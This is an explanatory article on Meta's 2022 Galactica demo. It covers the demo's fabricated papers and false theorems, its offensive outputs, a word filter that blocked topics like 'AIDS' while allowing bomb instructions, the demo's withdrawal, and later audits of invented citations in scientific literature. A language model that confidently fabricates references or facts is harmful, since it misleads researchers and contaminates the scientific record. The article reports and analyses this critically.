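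Users were posting faulty outputs within hours, some of them from ordinary questions of the kind the site invited. Michael Black, a director at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, asked about building 3D human avatars from a single image or video. Galactica returned a paper and a code repository that did not exist and credited them to Albert Pumarola, a real researcher at Meta. It attributed another invented paper to Thiemo Alldieck of Google. Gary Marcus found that 85 percent of an encyclopedia article Galactica wrote about him was incorrect, according to The Decoder's *Danger to science* (2022). CNET's reporter got unusable lecture notes on bone biology and an answer denying that one plus two is three, according to an article reprinted by World Culture Pictorial as *Meta Trained an AI on 48M Science Papers*. Academics writing in The Conversation asked about their own fields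 and got answers with the right technical terms but wrong details, such as a mixture of two related algorithms.

Mathematicians who use Lean, a program for checking proofs, also tried the demo and shared the results in *Galactica*, a thread on their forum (Xu, Ebner and colleagues, 2022). Johan Commelin asked about the Liquid Tensor Experiment, a project he had led to check a difficult modern theorem by computer. Galactica replied with a description of an Xbox 360 game released in July 2007 that used Kinect, a motion sensor that went on sale only in 2010.

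Commelin also asked for Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean. The theorem states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Galactica instead produced the statement that if an odd prime p divides aᵖ + bᵖ − cᵖ, then p divides a, b or c. This is false. When p = 3, a = b = 1 and c = 2, the expression equals 1 + 1 − 8 = −6, which is divisible by 3, but 3 divides neither 1 nor 2. The output used the right notation and looked professional, so a reader who didn't work through an example could easily have accepted it.

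Other outputs came from people trying to get something absurd or offensive. Greene, a journalist, got Galactica to write research papers and encyclopedia entries on the benefits of suicide, antisemitism and eating crushed glass. When he asked about the glass, it produced text recommending it as a source of "dietary silicon". Gizmodo described a generated article on linguistic prejudice which claimed that Black people "don't have a language of their own". According to *Meta Halts Academic Paper Generator AI Demo After 3 Days* (2022), users also got Galactica to produce claims that land squids exist and that 29 is the highest prime number.

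Nobody can estimate an error rate from these examples, because people post the outputs they find funny or alarming. But the examples do show that Galactica made errors even when prompts weren't hostile. Black and Commelin asked plain questions, of the sort a scientific reference tool has to answer, about subjects they knew well.

The team had anticipated offensive requests and put a filter on the demo, but it blocked legitimate queries and let harmful ones through. Vice reported that Willie Agnew, a computer science researcher, got no results for "queer theory", "racism" or "AIDS". The filter also refused articles about naked mole rats but allowed instructions for making a bomb. Taylor confirmed to Lambert that the team had blocked certain words, including some that were harmless in context, and that the filter itself caused a backlash. A word filter cannot distinguish a slur from a field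 of research that studies slurs, and it misses harmful requests phrased in ordinary words. Blocking legitimate queries was especially serious for a scientific tool because it made whole areas of medicine and social science unavailable.

The demo was still answering Commelin on the morning of Thursday 17 November. Meta disabled it that day. The Papers with Code account thanked people for their feedback and said the team had "paused the demo for now". Yann LeCun shared the post and added, "It's no longer possible to have some fun by casually misusing it. Happy?"

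Most accounts, including those of MIT Technology Review and VentureBeat (2023), say the demo was online for three days, which is correct if one counts the calendar days from Tuesday to Thursday. The tweets announcing its launch and its pause were posted about 47 hours apart, according to the times encoded in their ID numbers, so CNET's "within 48 hours" and Gizmodo's "two days" are also correct.

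### The reasons Meta's people gave

The notice contained no reason for the pause. According to Gizmodo, LeCun told CNET that the team had removed the demo because they were "so distraught by the vitriol on Twitter". A year later, Joelle Pineau told VentureBeat that Meta had taken it down "to make sure that people were not misled into using it".

The two reasons are compatible, but they may both be incomplete. Taylor told Lambert that he was not sure he could talk about how the demo came down, and that people would be astonished if they knew "the true reasons". He did not say what they were.

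### The weights stayed available

Meta withdrew only the demo. The team said in the pause notice that the models were still available to researchers who wanted to learn about the work or reproduce the results. Galactica had open weights in all five sizes, and unlike with OPT-175B, nobody had to apply for them. Some readers took the notice to mean that researchers had to ask for the models, and *Meta Halts Academic Paper Generator AI Demo After 3 Days* reported it that way. Xu posted a link to the models two days after the pause. A writer for AI Weirdness, who had missed the demo, experimented with the released model instead.

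Meta published the weights under CC BY-NC 4.0, a Creative Commons license that lets people copy and adapt a work for noncommercial purposes if they credit its source. The code is under Apache 2.0, which also permits commercial use. As with OPT, the ban on commercial use means the weights don't meet the usual definition of open source, although Taylor and colleagues wrote that they had made the model open source.

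In other ways, these terms were looser than OPT's. The Creative Commons license has no list of forbidden fields, and Meta cannot revoke it for people who follow its terms.

Without the demo, people needed a computer that could run the model. At two bytes per parameter, the largest version takes 240 gigabytes and needs several specialized chips. The 6.7-billion-parameter version takes about 13 gigabytes and fits on a good consumer graphics card.

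In July 2026, Hugging Face still offered the largest model, *GALACTICA 120 B (huge)*, for download under the same license and counted 701 downloads in the previous month. On the model card, the developers caution that Galactica is "often prone to hallucination", particularly on less popular and less cited concepts, and advise against using it in products without safeguards. PyPI still lists the software for running all five sizes, *API for the GALACTICA model*, though the team last updated the code repository in March 2023.

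## Was the withdrawal justified? The arguments and the later evidence

Meta's researchers and their critics agreed that the Galactica demo had produced false text. They disagreed about how much harm such text could do and whether the fault lay in the model or in how Meta had presented it.

### The case against the demo and the case for it

Michael Black had asked Galactica about 3D avatars and got back a paper that did not exist. He worried most that such text would slip into real scientific submissions, and he predicted on Twitter that this would happen, that the text would be hard to detect, and that other researchers would then cite it. Readers who doubt a claim in a paper can normally check its reference. An invented reference makes the claim look as if somebody has already checked it, even though there is no source to consult.

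Chirag Shah, who studies search technology at the University of Washington, thought companies were overselling language models as a way to find information. On launch day, LeCun had tweeted that Galactica would "generate a paper with relevant references, formulas, and everything". Andrew Gelman, a statistician at Columbia University, criticized LeCun's handling of the affair in *Bigshot chief scientist of major corporation can’t handle criticism*. LeCun replied in the comments that people should see the model as "a super predictive keyboard". The two descriptions fit very different tools, because someone using a predictive keyboard is already writing the paper and can reject a bad suggestion, while someone who types a title and gets a finished paper may know nothing about the subject.

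Besides posting a sarcastic tweet about the pause, LeCun told Gelman's readers that FAIR had put a research project online so that people could try it, find weaknesses and give feedback. He thought that many critics had overestimated the risks, that most had never used the model, and that some assumed the worst of anything connected with Meta. He compared the complaints about articles on antisemitism and crushed glass to demanding a ban on kitchen knives because people can stab each other. Andrew Ng, the founder of DeepLearning.AI, reported in *What the AI Community Can Learn from the Galactica Incident* that LeCun had also pointed out how little of the feared misuse of language models had happened.

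Gelman answered that anyone who invites the public to look for weaknesses should expect requests for articles on crushed glass. He was right. The knife comparison also doesn't fit a researcher who uses the tool as Meta intended, by asking for a reference, and receives an invented one. It fits a person who asks for an antisemitic article and knows what he is getting.

Gelman also objected to blaming critics for the loss of the demo, since Meta had decided to remove it. LeCun replied that the Papers with Code team had made the decision, not Meta's publicity staff or FAIR's management.

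Several people, including Julian Togelius, a computer scientist at New York University, defended the research but faulted the release. Ng called the work "technically interesting and impressive" but would have preferred a more thorough assessment of benefits and harms before the demo, perhaps through trials with limited access.

A year later, people at Meta said much the same. In the comment that Willison reproduced, Ross Taylor wrote that his team of eight was overstretched and "lost situational awareness", and that it had released a demo of a base model "without checks". He had assumed that people would take the model in good faith, "warts and all", and admitted that "we should have known better". Joelle Pineau told VentureBeat that the release had been low-key and that the gap between people's expectations and the state of the research was too big. She did not mention how far Meta itself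 had raised those expectations. The company's chief AI scientist had promised finished papers at the launch, so "low-key" seems inaccurate.

### The same errors in ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, thirteen days after Meta disabled the Galactica demo. According to VentureBeat, ChatGPT soon produced the same kind of confident, plausible falsehoods, a weakness OpenAI had described in its announcement. It gained an estimated 100 million monthly users in two months.

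ChatGPT invented references too. *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models* (2025) cites a study by Walters and Wilder, who found that 55 percent of the references generated by GPT-3.5, an early model behind ChatGPT, were entirely fabricated, compared with 18 percent for the later GPT-4. Pineau told VentureBeat that Galactica hallucinated less than other models because of its scientific training text. That may be true, but the Galactica team's citation test had not measured it. ChatGPT became a huge success despite fabricating references, so errors alone can't explain why Galactica's demo failed.

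OpenAI had trained ChatGPT to follow instructions and to refuse some of them, whereas Galactica only continued text. Lambert recalled that asking Galactica for a poem about a sad goldfish didn't work unless the user formatted the request as a heading, but then the model did a great job. Instruction training would have made the demo easier to use and prevented many of the offensive articles. It would have done less to prevent invented references, as the figure for GPT-3.5 shows. It can even make them more common, according to *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models*, because it tends to reward a confident answer over "I don't know". Taylor told Lambert that he wasn't sure instruction training would have helped, and that he didn't think a better model would have helped at all.

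His reason was Meta's reputation. He said the 2016 US election was still in people's minds, and the language-model revolution was always going to start at a company with a better reputation. Ng also thought distrust of Meta had played a part. He pointed out that Stability AI had released Stable Diffusion, an image generator, with few safeguards and had faced little criticism. But people don't usually rely on a generated picture for facts, so the companies' reputations weren't the only difference between the two cases. BlenderBot 3 is a better comparison, because Meta had kept that chatbot online despite its antisemitic remarks. Distrust of Meta had not been enough to end that demo in August, though it probably made the criticism of Galactica harsher.

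However, Galactica differed from ChatGPT in what it promised and who used it. People use a chatbot for many tasks that don't depend on accuracy, such as drafting an email, and Taylor thought the chat interface was a big part of ChatGPT's success. He also told Lambert that people judge language models against search, where accuracy matters more than creativity. Meta had invited that comparison, and the demo's users included specialists who could spot the mistakes in minutes. *Galactica’s dis-assemblage* (Chartier-Edwards, Grenier and Goujon, 2025) also examines the discrepancy between Meta's promotion and the model's "abysmal outputs", which it explains by how the technology works.

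The model's usefulness also depended on the user's expertise. Taylor told Lambert that Galactica correctly answered about 48 percent of the school mathematics problems in GSM8K on the first attempt. When the team drew 100 answers to each problem, at least one was correct for 98 percent of the problems. Researchers who can recognize a correct answer, or build software that does, can get a lot out of such a model, but a visitor who sees only one answer has no way of knowing whether it is correct.

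Meta could have fixed some of this without a better model. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, used an automatic title search to match 95.1 percent of the references in a huge collection of papers to real publications. The Papers with Code team had its own, incomplete index of papers and could have flagged every generated title that wasn't in it. This check would have caught most invented papers, but it would also have wrongly flagged some real ones. It would not have caught the false version of Fermat's Last Theorem, or real papers cited for things they don't say. Presentation accounts for much of the difference between Galactica's reception and ChatGPT's, but the critics were right that the model itself was unreliable.

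### Invented references in the scientific literature

Black's forecast is easier to test than most predictions about AI, because researchers can check whether a cited paper exists. Zhao and colleagues checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from 2020 to 2025. The papers came from three preprint servers (arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN) and from PubMed Central, an archive of biomedical journal articles. Some genuine references always fail to match database records because of formatting problems or gaps in the databases. The rate of unmatched references was fairly stable until late 2022, so the team used it as a baseline and counted the later excess as invented references.

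By August 2025 the excess was 0.39 percent of references on arXiv, 0.21 percent on bioRxiv, 0.27 percent in PubMed Central and 1.91 percent on SSRN, which hosts social science and law. Zhao and colleagues estimated that the four collections would gain 146,932 invented references in 2025, assuming the trend continued to the end of the year.

Maxim Topaz of Columbia University led another large audit, published in *The Lancet* and summarized in *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026). His team found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 biomedical papers, out of about 2.5 million. The share of papers with at least one fabricated reference rose from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 277 by early 2026.

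Both audits found that fabricated references have increased, but their estimates differ by a factor of more than twenty. Topaz's count for early 2026 was 56.9 fabricated references per 10,000 papers, according to a Chinese-language interview with him, *AI催生生物医学科研危机* (Lin, 2026). Papers in PubMed Central have about 51 references on average, so Zhao's 0.27 percent corresponds to roughly 1,400 per 10,000 papers. Topaz's team tried to confirm each fabrication individually and would have missed doubtful cases. Zhao's team instead based its estimate on the excess of references that couldn't be matched, which could include the effects of anything else that has made references harder to match since 2022. The true figure for biomedicine may well lie between the two estimates.

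AI researchers' own papers also contain invented references. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026) reports that GPTZero, which makes AI-detection software, scanned 4,841 papers accepted by the NeurIPS conference in 2025 and found 100 invented references in 53 of them. Three to five reviewers had read each paper. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) found nearly 300 papers with invented references at three language-technology conferences in 2024 and 2025, half of them at the most recent conference. At SIGCSE TS, a conference on computing education, invented references rose from 3 in 2025 to 17 in 2026, according to *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), which still describes them as relatively rare.

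Black was also right that fake references would be hard to catch. Zhao and colleagues estimated that 78.8 percent of nonexistent references submitted to arXiv got past its moderators, who don't systematically check reference lists. The team also followed 2,241 bioRxiv preprints with unmatched references into journals and found that 85.3 percent of the invented references remained. Topaz told Lin that he began his audit after an AI tool added a fake reference to a commentary he was polishing. He had checked every citation but missed the fake one, which a journal editor found. At the time of the audit, 98.4 percent of the affected papers had no correction or retraction.

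His third prediction, that researchers would cite the fakes, also has some support. Zhao and colleagues found a growing number of Google Scholar entries that match no real publication but already appear in papers' reference lists. They could not tell how often one author had copied a fake from another and how often a model had produced the same title twice.

LeCun's remark about misuse was fair when he made it, since the rate of unmatched references was steady until late 2022. But few people had used a capable language model by then, so the steady rate was weak evidence of what would happen once millions did. Deliberate misuse also turned out to be only part of the problem. Zhao and colleagues found that the later increase came mostly from papers with a small share of invented references, and much less from papers full of them. They think many authors accept a model's suggestions without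 checking them all.

### Whether Galactica had any part in it

None of these audits traces an invented reference to Galactica. Zhao and colleagues date the problem from ChatGPT's release, with the steepest rise beginning about eighteen months later, in mid-2024. They found more invented references in fields and papers whose wording suggested heavier use of language models. Topaz said the timing fits AI use but that his study did not establish the cause. Paper mills (businesses that sell fake research) and journals' weak checks also contributed.

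Galactica's weights have been available the whole time, and somebody may have used them to write a bad paper that nobody has traced to the model. But running them takes some skill and suitable hardware, while ChatGPT needs only a browser. ChatGPT also has far more users, so Galactica's share of such papers is almost certainly tiny.

The forecast was therefore accurate about language models in general but is little evidence about Galactica itself. Taking down the demo also did not protect the scientific literature, because a tool with the same fault reached far more people within two weeks and anyone determined to misuse Galactica could still download it. Pineau's concern that the demo would mislead its users is a better reason for the withdrawal, and a pause for repairs was reasonable. But Meta never reopened the demo, and so gave up the record of scientists' questions that Taylor's team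 had hoped to collect.

### More papers, and what they are worth

In September 2026 arXiv received 40,363 papers, or about 1,345 a day, compared with the 516 a day cited in the Galactica paper. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026), which announced a limit on arXiv submissions, reports that monthly submissions took eight years to double, from 9,869 in September 2016 to 20,569 in September 2024, and then nearly doubled again in two. The September 2026 papers generated almost 9,000 support tickets.

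Boboris attributed part of the growth to AI tools that make some parts of research faster and easier. arXiv still lets authors use these tools. She called the limit a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation. Her figures don't show how many of the additional papers are wrong or worthless.

Some of them are surely good. Avasthi (2026), who drafted her objection to the limit with an AI model, argued that a researcher with AI tools can now get from a question to a result in days instead of months. She wrote that a cap of two submissions a month ties the pace of published science to the time volunteer moderators have. Zhao and colleagues found that authors who cited nonexistent papers had published far less than comparable authors before 2023 and had caught up by 2025. They consider this consistent with other studies in which language models increased scientists' output, especially among less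 experienced researchers. Part of the effect may be selection, because someone who writes more papers has more chances to include a fake reference. The number of papers is also a poor measure of what science has gained.

Language models may also change whose work gets noticed. Taylor told Lambert that his team had worried about a "rich get richer" effect if Galactica suggested citations inside Overleaf. They were reassured because larger versions of the model came closer to how scientists actually cite. In the papers Zhao and colleagues studied, the real scientists named in invented references had 68.8 percent more publications than those named in comparable genuine references. The real references in the same papers also leaned towards prominent authors, so this harm would remain even if every cited paper existed.

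### What Meta changed

Meta released Llama on 24 February 2023 and required researchers to fill out a form to get it. VentureBeat reported that when LeCun was asked why, he said that when Meta had made Galactica available to everyone, "people threw vitriol at our face" and said it would destroy the fabric of society.

That can't be the whole explanation. Meta had required an application for OPT-175B in May 2022, six months before it released Galactica. Llama's application form returned to that practice, and Galactica, with all its weights open from the first day, was the exception. The backlash may still have decided which precedent Meta followed. LeCun's answer is evidence for that, but he gave it as a retort to critics, and Meta might have required an application for Llama anyway.

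Access to the weights stayed restricted for about a week, until someone posted a download link on 4chan, an anonymous message board. By July, Meta had released Llama 2 for commercial use. If Galactica made the company more cautious about releasing weights, it was only for a short time.

Pineau described a different lesson, telling VentureBeat that Galactica had come without a guide to responsible use, "which we've learned to do", that Meta had probably misjudged people's expectations, and that today "we would just manage the release". These changes concern how Meta explains a model, which is where she and Taylor thought the company had gone wrong. Galactica also had a more direct influence, since Taylor went on to work on Llama. He told Lambert that his team of eight, competing with perhaps 200 people at OpenAI, had released the demo early because it wanted to be first. Llama instead succeeded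 by letting OpenAI go first and then offering an open alternative.

Meta has since moved away from open weights and partly back. In 2026 it introduced Muse Spark, its first new AI model in a year, as a closed model, according to *Life After Llama*. On 10 August it released the weights of Muse Glimmer, which is small enough to run on a computer with a single graphics card, according to Reuters' *Meta launches new AI model as Zuckerberg champions open-weight push* (2026). The same day Zuckerberg published an essay warning against control of advanced AI by a select few, according to ABC News' *Zuckerberg manifesto pushes open-source approach on AI as Meta releases latest model* (2026). The much larger Muse Spark Open, with 816 billion parameters, followed on 15 October, announced in Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026). The terms are looser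 than in 2022, when Meta banned commercial use of both OPT and Galactica. Muse Glimmer has an Apache 2.0 license, which allows commercial use, according to Baseten, a company that hosts AI models. Meta's own license for Muse Spark Open has "limited commercial terms" under which many developers pay nothing. Meta offers that model's weights for download, whereas it gave OPT-175B, about a fifth of the size, only to approved applicants. It also gave Muse Spark Open additional safety training because the weights are open, which it had not done for either 2022 model.
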